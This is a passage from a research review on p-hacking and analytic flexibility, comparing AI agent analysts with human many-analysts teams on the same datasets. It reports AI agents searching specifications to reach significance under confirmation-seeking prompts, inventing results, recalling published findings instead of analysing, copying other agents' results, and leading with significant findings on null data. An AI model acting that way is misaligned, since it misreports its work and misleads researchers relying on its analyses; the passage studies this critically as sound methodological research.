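| 100 | 0.5 | 1.77 SE | 40% |

Ten specifications that often disagree are more useful to a p-hacker than 100 that nearly always agree.

A randomised experiment with one clear outcome is closer to the upper rows. Random assignment balances participants' background characteristics on average, so adding or dropping a control variable usually changes the estimate only a little. Randomisation alone does not prevent a successful search, though. The employment trial was randomised, but its nine outcomes and many possible subgroups gave the agents plenty of differing estimates.

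In an observational study, without random assignment of the treatment, specifications also differ in how much confounding they remove. In the class-size data, for example, the estimates with and without control variables were far apart. More data would make each estimate more precise without closing such a gap, so an agent looking for a large effect could report a badly confounded estimate with a very small p-value.

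In studies that compare cases on either side of a cut-off, such as candidates who barely won an election and candidates who barely lost, the analyst also has to decide how close to the cut-off a case must be. A narrow window leaves few cases and a noisy estimate, so estimates from different windows can easily differ. A cut-off design was also the easiest to p-hack in the *p-hacking-skills* simulations, though partly because of a faulty test.

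A few choices can account for most of a design's flexibility. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' code for the minimum-wage data, most of the differences in significance came from the choice of employment measure and the choice of whether to include a separate baseline for each restaurant chain. The agents did not make these choices only to get a small p-value, since they measured employment as full-time-equivalent jobs excluding managers 39% of the time even when that was not the most significant option.

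Asher's four papers are too few to establish a link between flexibility and inflation by themselves. Even if the designs ranked in the same order on both, chance would produce that match one time in 24. The papers also differ in other ways that might matter. But there are strong statistical reasons to expect such a link, which makes the result easier to believe.

### When the model only writes the report

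Balani and Panda gave their model a fixed summary of finished results, so it could not search for different estimates and could change only how it described the existing ones. The synthetic results came from an imagined experiment that compared a special prompt with a control condition in four kinds of task, including moral conflicts. The summary reported an opinion score and a measure of text similarity.

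There were four versions of the summary, each with a different pattern.

| Pattern | Cases | Opinion score, control and treated | Change in text similarity, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 120 | 0.583 and 0.867 | 0.171 to 0.213 |
| Confounded effect | 120 | 0.842 and 0.825 | −0.062 to −0.029 |
| Well-powered null | 120 | 0.817 and 0.817 | −0.006 to 0.004 |
| Underpowered null | 24 | 0.750 and 0.792 | −0.171 to 0.024 |

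In the confounded version, text similarity fell significantly, but the special prompt had no significant effect in a regression that controlled for response length (p = 0.54). The apparent effect was therefore due to length.

The two null results support different conclusions. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) separates null results that are evidence of absence, which come from high-powered tests, from those that are only an absence of evidence. The interval for the well-powered null implies a standard error of about 0.0026, so the study would almost certainly have detected a change of 0.01. The standard error for the underpowered null is about 0.05, so that study would miss a change of 0.1 about half the time, and the correct conclusion is that the effect may or may not exist.

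Balani and Panda paired each summary with four requests. One was neutral, and another asked for complete honesty. A third told the model to search for any sign of significance and make the most persuasive positive case. The last demanded brutal criticism and told the model to ignore positive interpretations. None asked for a false statement. The model wrote 30 reports for each of the 16 combinations, 480 in total.

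A language model given the correct interpretation then judged each report. It recorded a factual shift if the report's conclusion was wrong, and a tone shift if the conclusion was essentially right but the language or emphasis was more positive or negative than a neutral restatement. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of reports with a factual shift and the second is the share with a tone shift.

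| Pattern | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10% | 3%, 47% | 97%, 100% |
| Confounded effect | 0%, 7% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 13% | 0%, 83% |
| Well-powered null | 0%, 0% | 0%, 7% | 0%, 90% | 7%, 100% |
| Underpowered null | 3%, 3% | 13%, 7% | 100%, 97% | 70%, 100% |

The request to seek significance almost never produced a claim of a positive effect. On the well-powered null, it changed the tone of 27 of the 30 reports but none of their conclusions. On the underpowered null, the judge found a factual shift in every report, but most correctly did not claim an effect and mentioned the small sample. Their error was calling the result a clean or credible null, because 24 cases are too few to establish that.

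The request for positive signals led to overconfidence about a null, possibly because the user had also asked why the findings could be important. When there is no effect to promote, a model can still make the result sound important by saying that it settles the question. This would also explain why a separate check found few reports that presented a result more favourably than the data allowed. The judge flagged only five of the 480, so most of the 27 changes in tone on the well-powered null can't have been attempts to suggest an effect.

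The request to be brutally critical harmed reports of a real effect the most. In 29 of 30 such reports, the model cast doubt on a strong and consistent result, citing, for example, the sample size or the suspicious similarity of the effects across tasks. The judge found that these reports reached the wrong conclusion, which goes beyond the one-sided list expected when a user asks only for weaknesses. Researchers who use such a prompt to guard against false positives may therefore discard real effects.

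Balani and Panda conclude that a confound in the data almost entirely blocks shifts in both the facts and the tone of reports. The facts never shifted in 120 reports, but critical framing still changed the tone of 83% of the reports on the confounded effect. The factual result is also less impressive than it looks, because the effect really is suspect and a critical request therefore pushes the model towards the correct answer. In all four kinds of task, the summary data also flagged the effect as failing the robustness check, so the model may only have had to repeat that warning.

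Asking for honesty did not improve on the neutral request. The judge found factual shifts in one of 120 reports written under the neutral request and four of 120 written under the honest request, a difference that chance could easily explain. Counting hedging words would not have identified the faulty reports. On the underpowered null, reports averaged 1.6 hedging words under both the honest request and the request to seek significance, but factual shifts appeared in 13% of reports under the honest request and 100% under the request to seek significance.

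### How far to trust the judge's scores

The judge's two marks sometimes contradict each other. A "tone shift" mark is supposed to mean that the conclusion was right, but at least 29 of the 30 reports on the underpowered null received both marks when the analyst was asked to seek significance. The same is true of the reports on the real effect under the critical request. In these groups, "tone shift" can only mean that the tone changed as well as the facts. The marks are consistent for the well-powered null when the analyst was asked to seek significance, because no conclusion changed.

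Model judges can also be inconsistent. Balani and Panda cite a test of 14 judges in which some contradicted themselves up to 66% of the time when the same question was phrased positively and then negatively. Their own judge had the advantage of knowing the correct interpretation, but the headline figure of 100% depends on a fine distinction between a factual error and a strong choice of words in the phrase "credible null". A more lenient judge might have counted many of those reports as changes in tone.

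Each pattern also had only one summary. Thirty reports on the same numbers reliably show what the model does with those numbers, but they are weak evidence about other underpowered studies. The paper's p-values can also overstate the certainty of its results. For the real effect under critical framing, the paper reports p = 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵, which assumes that the rate under neutral framing is exactly one in 10,000. Thirty neutral reports without a factual shift can't establish a rate that low. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need this assumption, gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. The difference between the two requests is still clear, but only for this summary and this model, which Balani and Panda do not name.

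### Changed facts and changed tone

The distinction between facts and tone is useful, even though the judge applied it imperfectly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have used the word "sycophancy" both for agreeing with a user's false claim and for praising the user excessively. In a statistical report, agreeing with a false claim makes the conclusion wrong, while excessive praise can leave every statement correct but give a busy reader the wrong impression.

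A report can draw a wrong conclusion from correct statistics. With the shuffled data on affairs, Rewolinski's agent reported an association that its own tests did not support. A reader could catch this mistake by checking the statistics in the report. Checking them would not be enough to catch the inflated estimates in Asher's experiment, because the agent's search had changed the numbers themselves. The reader would also need to know which other specifications the agent had tried.

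A planted-null test that scores only the verdict would miss both of the main problems in Balani and Panda's null reports. The 27 reports with a changed tone had the right conclusion, so they would count as correct. The overconfident reports on the underpowered null would also count as correct if the true effect were zero, because "no effect" would then be the right answer, however weak the evidence. To catch this overconfidence, a tester could add small datasets in which the effect is real but hard to detect. An agent that also calls the null "clean" in those datasets would be drawing a conclusion its data can't support.

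### Whether the results hold for newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex have since had several successors, and findings about language models can become outdated quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a claim as expired if its fitted effect had fallen to a fifth of the original or less. 44% of the claims had expired, including six of the 11 about sycophancy and deception.

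Newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them, but they adjust their praise to the user's preferences more than older models did. If statistical reports follow the same pattern, newer models will give way to the user on facts less often, and more of the remaining problem will be in the tone of their reports.

Queen and Zou also found that models have become less susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but remain vulnerable to them. The reframed request in Asher's experiment worked much like a jailbreak, so newer agents might resist it more often. But other kinds of framing still affect newer agents, as the optimistic sentence in Liu's experiments affected Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

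## Human teams given the same data

An AI agent's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same task. The closest evidence comes from many-analysts studies, in which independent teams of researchers test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020) asked 70 teams nine yes-or-no questions about brain activity. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the four, had 164 teams look for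 six trends in a financial market.

| Data | Teams | Spread of results | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards in football | 29 | Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, median 1.31 | 69% of teams |
| Brain scans | 70 | Yes-or-no answers only | About 6% to 84% of teams, depending on the hypothesis |
| Immigration and social policy | 73 | Large negative to large positive effects | 25% of estimates negative, 17% positive |
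| Trading in share-index futures | 164 | For market efficiency, the middle half of estimates spans 6.7 percentage points a year | 4% to 76% of teams, depending on the hypothesis |

### How far apart the teams were

The football data cover 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and include the number of red cards each player received from each referee he met during his career. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs. An odds ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference. The median estimate of 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest.

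The estimates differ less than their range of 0.89 to 2.93 suggests. Twenty of the 29 lie between 1.18 and 1.48, and all but two are above 1. The highest is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66.

The 20 significant results and the nine non-significant ones also differ less than that split suggests. The estimate of 2.93 was not significant, while another team's estimate of 1.03 was, because its confidence interval was very narrow. Six of the nine teams without a significant result had confidence intervals that included the median estimate of 1.31, so they had not found evidence against the effect that most of the others reported.

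Thresholds had a similar influence in the brain-imaging study. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the data came from 108 people who made risky decisions in a scanner. Each hypothesis was about activity in one brain region. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the raw scans in the same way. About 84% of teams reported significant activity for one hypothesis, about 6% for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% for each of the remaining five.

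The teams also submitted whole-brain maps of their test statistics with no threshold applied. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis that displayed the weaker results along with the significant ones and found more consistency between teams than researchers had recognised. Two teams with nearly identical maps can give opposite answers if a region falls just above the threshold in one map and just below it in the other.

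Teams in the finance study disagreed more, relative to the uncertainty researchers normally report. They received 17 years of trading records for futures on a European share index. For each concept, such as market efficiency (roughly, how unpredictable price changes are), each team chose a measure and estimated its average yearly change. For efficiency, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points.

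Menkveld and colleagues call this span the nonstandard error. The ordinary standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample if the analysis stayed the same. Its median here was 2.5 points. With a standard error of that size, the middle half of normally distributed estimates would span about 3.4 points. The choice of analysis therefore created about twice as much spread as sampling did, and a team's own confidence interval does not include the spread from analysis choices.

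Between 6 and 125 of the 164 teams found a significant trend, depending on the hypothesis. Because so many teams were testing each hypothesis, these counts use a threshold much stricter than 5%, and so can't be compared directly with the football teams' 69%.

Only the immigration study produced many significant results in both directions. Its teams used surveys from 31 countries that asked whether the government should be responsible for things such as pensions, health care and jobs. They submitted 1,261 models between them, of which 1,253 gave numerical results. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, 17% were significantly positive, and just over half were not significant. When asked for a verdict, the teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of 89 conclusions, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. (Some teams gave separate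 conclusions for two measures of immigration.)

### What the recorded choices explain

Breznau and colleagues tried to explain the spread in estimates. They catalogued 166 features of the models and teams, including the statistical method, the countries included and the software. They then used the 107 features that at least three teams shared to predict the estimates. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance, and researchers' characteristics, such as expertise and prior beliefs, explained at most another 1.2%. In total, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained, as did 82.4% of the variance between teams.

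Analytic choices still matter, because the teams had the same survey data and the differences between their results must come from something they did with it or added to it. Breznau and colleagues also had a computer generate 2,304 models by combining choices from a menu. In those models, 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variation in results. Every choice was recorded, so most of the unexplained variation probably comes from the way choices combine. For example, dropping a country might change the estimate only in models that also use a particular measure of immigration. The researchers looked for such combinations among the real teams, but with only 71 sets of numerical results they could include at most seven pairs of choices at a time. The unexplained 95% among the teams shows that a list of choices predicts an estimate poorly, but it does not show that the estimates are arbitrary.

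The football teams' choices had a modest influence on their estimates. They used 21 combinations of control variables. The median odds ratio was 1.21 for teams that used linear models, 1.34 for logistic models and 1.36 for Poisson models, which are designed for counts. Neither statistical expertise nor the quality of the analysis plans explained the spread. Teams whose plans other analysts consistently rated well had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest, and their estimates varied just as much.

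Quality mattered more in the finance study. Nonstandard errors were a third smaller when peer ratings were one standard deviation higher, and a quarter smaller when reproducibility (whether others could regenerate the results from the team's code) was one standard deviation higher. Reviewers' feedback also brought the teams' results closer together. The finance study had 164 teams and six hypotheses, which made such patterns easier to detect than in the football study.

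### Beliefs and estimates

There is little evidence that the football teams found what they expected. The correlation between the team leader's belief before the analysis and the team's final estimate was only 0.14. For leaders' beliefs when the teams submitted their final reports, the correlation was 0.43, which suggests that the results changed the beliefs. But with only 29 teams, the 95% interval for the initial correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong influence of prior beliefs on the results.

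Breznau and colleagues likewise found no significant association between researchers' attitudes to immigration and their estimates. But Borjas and Breznau (2026), analysing the same experiment, found that teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it tended to estimate more negative effects. Teams with strong views in either direction also received lower ratings from their peers.

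The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A belief can shift the average estimate but explain little of the variation. A correlation of 0.2, for example, accounts for only 4% of the variance. With 71 teams, a correlation of that size would be significant only about 40% of the time, so the first analysis could easily have missed it. It is hard to tell whether beliefs caused the later result, because the researchers brought their own views to the experiment and may have differed in other ways, such as discipline or training.

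### Did the teams answer the same question?

Critics of these studies argue that much of the disagreement comes from vague questions. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football data and concluded that the teams had interpreted the research question differently. Once Auspurg and Brüderl specified which quantity to estimate and chose control variables to suit it, the results varied only within a narrow range.

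Twenty teams controlled for a player's position on the field and nine did not, and the two approaches could give different answers that are both correct. If darker-skinned players were more often defenders, and defenders received more red cards, an analysis without the control would test whether darker-skinned players are sent off more often overall. An analysis with it would test whether they are sent off more often than lighter-skinned players in the same position.

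Some other choices were closer to mistakes. Ten teams initially controlled for a player's league or club, but the dataset gave only his league and club at the time of collection, while the red cards came from his whole career. After one team leader found that these controls might be producing non-significant results, the organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without them and let them revise their answers. The published spread reflects the revised choices, so it leaves out some disagreement that discussion could resolve.

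Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, similarly objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses rather than one. The teams had at least two measures of immigration (the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly change) and six outcomes ranging from health care to housing. Immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits but increase support for public health care, in which case estimates with opposite signs would not contradict each other.

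In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke, two of the original authors, agree that careful specification matters but say they never set out to find the best test of the hypothesis. They wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a general hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. This is a fair defence of the experiment, because published papers often do leave the exact quantity open, and their readers face the uncertainty that the study measured. But the objection changes the remedy, since more precise questions would remove some of the spread even if the analysts did not improve. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) also treats part of the variability as avoidable and attributes it to three pitfalls in how analysts approach a problem.

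### Why disagreement is not a false-positive rate

The true effect was unknown in all four studies, so comparing the teams' results can't show which teams were right. In the football study, 69% of teams reported that skin tone had a significant effect on red cards. If the two are unrelated, that is a very high false positive rate, but if they are related, it is a respectable detection rate, and the other 31% of teams missed a real effect.

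The problem is easier to see if team i's estimate is written as

θ + s + b + aᵢ,

where θ is the true effect, s is the sampling error in the dataset, b is any bias that affects every team, and aᵢ is the part due to the team's own choices. The first three terms are the same for everyone, so comparing teams reveals only how much aᵢ varies.

Agreement among the teams would therefore not prove them right. If players' behaviour on the field varied with skin tone in ways that the data don't record, every team would overestimate referees' bias. At the end of the project, the analysts agreed more strongly that unrecorded factors such as behaviour explained the association (an average of 4.2 out of 7) than that biased referees did (3.4).

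Even if the true effect were zero, a study that gave many teams the same dataset could not measure a false-positive rate. If 29 teams all ran the same sound test on one null dataset, all 29 would report an effect 5% of the time, and none would the rest of the time. Measuring the rate requires many null datasets, such as Liu's 110.

The immigration study comes closest to revealing errors, because some of its significant estimates are positive and others are negative. If every model estimated the same effect, at least 17% of the estimates must be significant and wrong, and if that effect was zero, 42% are. But if Engzell is right that the models estimated different effects, perhaps none of the estimates were wrong.

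The variation in aᵢ in these studies measures how much room an analyst has for p-hacking. Someone who ran all 29 football analyses and reported only one could choose a null result or a large effect, and point to a competent team that had used the same method.

The teams themselves had little reason to do this. The football analysts knew that others would see their work, and their publication did not depend on a significant result. Breznau and colleagues promised participants co-authorship whatever their results, and collected each team's analysis plan before it ran its models. Most of these teams submitted at least 12 models, one for each combination of the six outcomes and two immigration measures. GPT-6-Luna, working with survey data on a similar question, led with the outcome of the six that had the clearest negative estimate.

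Silberzahn and colleagues distinguish their result from p-hacking. If every team had registered its analysis in advance, no team could have chosen a model because of the result it gave, but the teams would still have registered different models and obtained different estimates.

### Human analysts with a known answer

A few experiments have given people data in which the experimenters knew which effects were real. Zgraggen and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, asked participants to explore synthetic datasets with a charting tool and report what they noticed. More than 60% of the reported insights were false. Looking through many charts is a form of multiple testing, even if nobody calculates a p-value.

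*Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* (Veronese, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest closer to a many-analysts study. PET scans use a radioactive tracer and can measure how much of a substance binds to receptors in the brain. The organisers simulated scans of five people before and after a drug, and reduced the binding in six regions by 18% to 27%. Fourteen specialist teams had to find the regions without knowing what the tracer or the drug was.

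Thirteen teams found the two largest regions and eight found the third. Nearly all the teams missed the other three, which were small and had the weakest effects. The teams used different methods but would have reported much the same results in a paper.

The teams also marked areas where nothing had changed. Veronese and colleagues say that false positives should make up only 5% of all positive results, and that just four teams met this standard, while the others averaged about 34%. The paper gives a lower figure elsewhere that is hard to reconcile with this one, so 34% is at best approximate.

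A 5% significance threshold limits how often *unaffected* places appear to change, not the share of positive results that are false, so it is also the wrong standard here. The six regions totalled about 7 cubic centimetres, in a brain of perhaps 1,200 cubic centimetres. Even if a team found all of that volume, and 34% of everything it marked was false, the false part would occupy less than 4 cubic centimetres, or about 0.3% of the brain. Many of the false positives also bordered the real regions, so the teams had often overestimated the size of a real effect rather than reported one where none existed.

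The 60% in Zgraggen's experiment is also a share of findings, and it would have been lower if the datasets had contained more real patterns. Neither figure is comparable to the 98% of null datasets in which GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result. The true effect in Simmons and colleagues' study of the Beatles song was zero, but they p-hacked on purpose to show that it could be done.

A direct human baseline would require giving separate null datasets to many teams, with the same request and freedom that the agents had. This would be expensive. Menkveld and colleagues estimate that their project took about 27 years of work, at two months for each team. At that pace, having one team analyse each of 110 null datasets would take more than 18 years of work. AI agents are far cheaper to run, and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) and *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao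 and Xiao, 2026) use them to repeat the human studies' designs.

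## AI analysts set beside human teams

In experiments from 2026, AI agents given the same data disagreed with each other, sometimes about the direction of an effect. The agents could make the same choices that divided the human teams, but they differed over fewer choices than people do. Copies of one model might be expected to agree more than human researchers because they share the same training.

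### Three datasets and five framings

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each agent tested one of three hypotheses. The first was the football question about skin tone and red cards. The second, tested on data from a randomised trial, was that AI assistance slows programmers down. The third, tested on American election surveys, was that professed ideology and policy views are more closely linked among people who watch more television news.

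The instructions specified the exact quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, which removed the differences in interpretation that critics had found in the human football study. The agents still chose the sample, control variables, model and standard errors, and their results still differed. On the television question, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among analyses that passed an audit, and the spread was similarly wide for the other two datasets.

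Each agent also received one of five framings. Agents given the neutral framing were asked for a rigorous analysis. Those given the sceptical one read that the hypothesis was probably false, and those given the enthusiastic one read that it was true and that the result was the last piece needed for a paper. The confirmation-seeking framing was an instruction to search exhaustively for the most favourable specification the agent could defend and present that as the main result. The fifth and strongest framing added an instruction to succeed by any means.

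In all three datasets and with all four models, a larger share of analyses supported the hypothesis under the strongest confirmation-seeking framing than under the sceptical one. The gap was 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The true answers are unknown, but the 66-point gap means that if AI does slow programmers down, at least 66% of the sceptical analyses failed to support a true hypothesis, and if it doesn't, at least 66% of those under the strongest confirmation-seeking framing supported a false one.

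Telling the agent what to believe affected its results much less than telling it to search. The sceptical and enthusiastic framings gave only modestly different results, which fits the weak link between beliefs and estimates in the human studies. Under the same framing, the models' support rates differed widely on the football and programming questions but were similar on the television question.

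### What an AI auditor removed

In pilot runs, some agents invented their results, and others recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full log of every run. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The table gives the percentage it rejected.

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Enthusiastic | Confirmation-seeking | Strongest |
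|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All four | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between framings, most of all on the programming question, but did not eliminate them. Support rates changed little under the first three framings and more under the confirmation-seeking ones, because there the auditor often found that the agent had searched through specifications or claimed too much.

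Even so, 43% of the runs under the strongest framing passed the audit. Some of those agents may have ignored the instruction to search, and others may have found a favourable specification that was sound. An auditor that judges each analysis on its merits has little reason to reject a sound specification found by searching, just as a reviewer had nothing to correct in the final programs from the employment trial.

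The rejection rates are an imperfect measure of misconduct. The auditor's criteria called for two-sided p-values, while the confirmation-seeking framings told agents to use one-sided tests, so an agent could be marked down for following its instructions. The auditor was also the same model as one of the analysts, Sonnet, and under the neutral framing it rejected only 5% of Sonnet's runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but a model may also be lenient towards work that resembles its own. Bertran and colleagues consider how to evaluate such auditors an open question. They also found that in just under 1% of analyses, the verdict contradicted the direction of the agent's own estimate. The auditor did not catch these cases reliably, so a simple program compared the two and corrected them.

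The agents disagreed much less when they started from a detailed plan. Bertran and colleagues gave them one human team's written method from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's. For that method, at least, the decisions the team had not written down made little difference to the estimates.

### One fund and 150 agents

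Gao and Xiao describe a single experiment, modelled on the human finance study, in two papers. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reported it in March, and the second paper presented it again in November as the pilot for a larger project. The two papers therefore do not independently confirm each other.

The experiment used 100 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each received ten years of trading records, about 7 billion rows, for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The agents estimated yearly trends in six properties of the market. Each agent worked in an isolated environment because some had copied other agents' results in trial runs without isolation.

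| Property | Median trend, % a year | Width of the middle half of estimates | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed measure | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Realised spread (roughly, a dealer's gross profit) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
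| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

The largest disagreement was about trading volume. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of nearly 5%. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so it can rise even when fewer shares are traded. Neither group was wrong, because the question, "Did daily trading volume change over time?", did not specify which measure to use.

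When estimates fall into two groups this far apart, the width of the middle half depends heavily on the size of each group. If fewer than a quarter of the agents had counted shares, the middle half would have contained only dollar estimates and its width would have been close to zero. Each model also tends to favour particular methods. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which describes how closely successive price changes resemble each other. All the Opus agents used a variance ratio, which compares price variation over longer and shorter periods. A different mix of Sonnet and Opus could therefore have produced a different spread even if no agent had changed its method.

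For market efficiency, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 2.4 percentage points a year, compared with 6.7 for the human teams. This comparison is rough because the human teams studied European futures over a different period. The agents' methods are better evidence that their choices were narrower. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend over time, on either raw values or logarithms. None used the percentage change from one period to the next, a method that many human teams used and that added greatly to their disagreement. Gao and Xiao cite another experiment in which 158 copies of GPT-5.2 wrote code for the human teams' original task without seeing the data, and also concentrated on a narrow set of methods.

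A narrower spread could mean that the agents avoided poor methods or that they all overlooked the same good ones, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Written reviews and model answers

After the first round, each agent received written reviews of its report from one Sonnet and one Opus reviewer and could revise its analysis. In a third round, it saw the five reports with the highest review scores and could revise again.

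The reviews barely changed the spread of estimates, although agents revised theirs in different directions. The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. Among agents using the same type of measure, the range covered by the middle half of estimates narrowed by 80% to 99% where estimates converged. Many agents also switched measures. Of the 87 that had used autocorrelation for market efficiency, 62 changed to the variance ratio after seeing reports that used it.

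Agreement did not increase in every case. For market efficiency, the overall spread grew because the top reports introduced new options that only some agents adopted. For volatility, the March paper contradicts itself, describing an increase in one place and a collapse in another.

The human finance teams' disagreement fell by 47% over four rounds, which also included feedback and the best-rated papers. That figure covers the whole process, so it can't be compared with the effect of the agents' written reviews alone. For both the human teams and the agents, the fall in disagreement is easier to establish than any gain in accuracy. Gao and Xiao attribute the agents' convergence largely to imitation, and the agents' switch from one defensible measure to another supports this. If the top-rated reports had shared a mistake, imitation would have spread it, and the agents would have agreed more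 closely while becoming less accurate.

The later project uses agents to list alternative analyses instead of relying on the agents to agree. One agent lists the choices in a published paper that could have been made differently. Before anyone sees a result, another rejects the options it considers invalid. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten studies from a management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates. In seven of the studies, 30% or fewer of the valid specifications produced a significant result in the published direction.

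Those low percentages depend on which choices the agents judged valid, and in three papers the agents rejected the original researchers' main choice. The method also often required more conservative standard errors, which make significance harder to reach whether or not an effect is real. A low percentage is therefore a good reason to examine a paper's assumptions, but it doesn't prove that the finding is false.

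### Why a similar spread does not mean a similar error rate

The football data allow a closer comparison between people and agents. Rewolinski and colleagues found that 76% of human analyses and 86% of their agent's analyses answered "yes" to the question about skin tone and red cards. The human study had only 29 teams, so chance could easily explain the 10-point gap. However, the agent's scores formed two clusters, while the human scores were spread out.

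Two clusters could mean that one either-or decision, like the choice between dollars and shares, largely determined the agent's answer. Running the agent again could then reveal a real sensitivity in the analysis. But a model that rates its confidence from 0 to 100 may also produce clusters because it favours a few round numbers, in which case another run would show only how the model uses the scale.

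The agent gave much lower scores on shuffled football data, but the human teams never received such data and might have done better or worse than the agent. The similar shares of "yes" answers therefore do not show that people and agents make false claims equally often.

The amount of disagreement among analysts doesn't indicate their error rate. Suppose 100 analysts receive the same null dataset from the employment trial. If each picks one of its 18 comparisons at random before seeing the data, their estimates will differ widely, but each analyst has only a 5% chance of reporting a significant effect. If all 100 instead run every comparison and report the one with the smallest p-value, they will agree perfectly, but there is a 60% chance that they are all reporting a false finding, assuming the comparisons are independent.

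Strong agreement can therefore be a product of p-hacking, and wide disagreement can exist among analysts who are all using sound tests.

### Finding the choices in the code

To explain why agents disagree, researchers need to know what each one did. They usually classify each analysis using a list of expected choices, such as the type of model and the control variables. The list can miss choices its makers did not anticipate. For example, it might include controlling for a footballer's position but not dropping players with few matches.

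*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) builds the list from the code instead. A language model reads each script with its report and extracts every concrete decision and the lines of code that carry it out. It then merges identical decisions that are worded differently, such as "drop missing values" and "use complete cases only". Next, it groups alternatives that answer the same question, such as linear and logistic regression. Alternatives have to exclude each other, so evidence that two options occur together in the same analysis counts against grouping them. A person settles the cases that the software can't resolve.

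The software labels every remaining line of code, such as one that loads a file or draws a chart, as containing no decision. Labeling every line exposes what Balaji and colleagues call silent decisions, which appear in the code but not in the report.

Balaji and colleagues cite earlier work on AI analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recovered items did not fit the fixed list, and an unlisted decision changed a conclusion. When they applied their own method to a collection of AI analyses of the football question, they found a few common choices, many rare ones, and measurable gaps between the code and the reports.

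Unlisted choices may also help explain some results from the fund data. The most influential choice on Gao and Xiao's list explained 95% of the variance in estimates of trading volume, but only 17% for market efficiency and 14% for the realised spread. The remaining variance could come from several listed choices acting together or from unlisted ones. A fixed list makes it hard to tell which, and it can make the analyses look more alike than they are.

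The method works from each run's script and report, so it misses any specifications that the agent tried and then left out of both. Only the session log preserves those. A language model extracts the decisions and can misread code, so the software links each decision to the original lines for a person to check.

### Experts who work with an agent

A common safeguard is to have an expert check the agent's work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the computing while the expert still makes the important decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested that assumption directly in a randomised trial, in which practitioners of causal inference followed the agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions.

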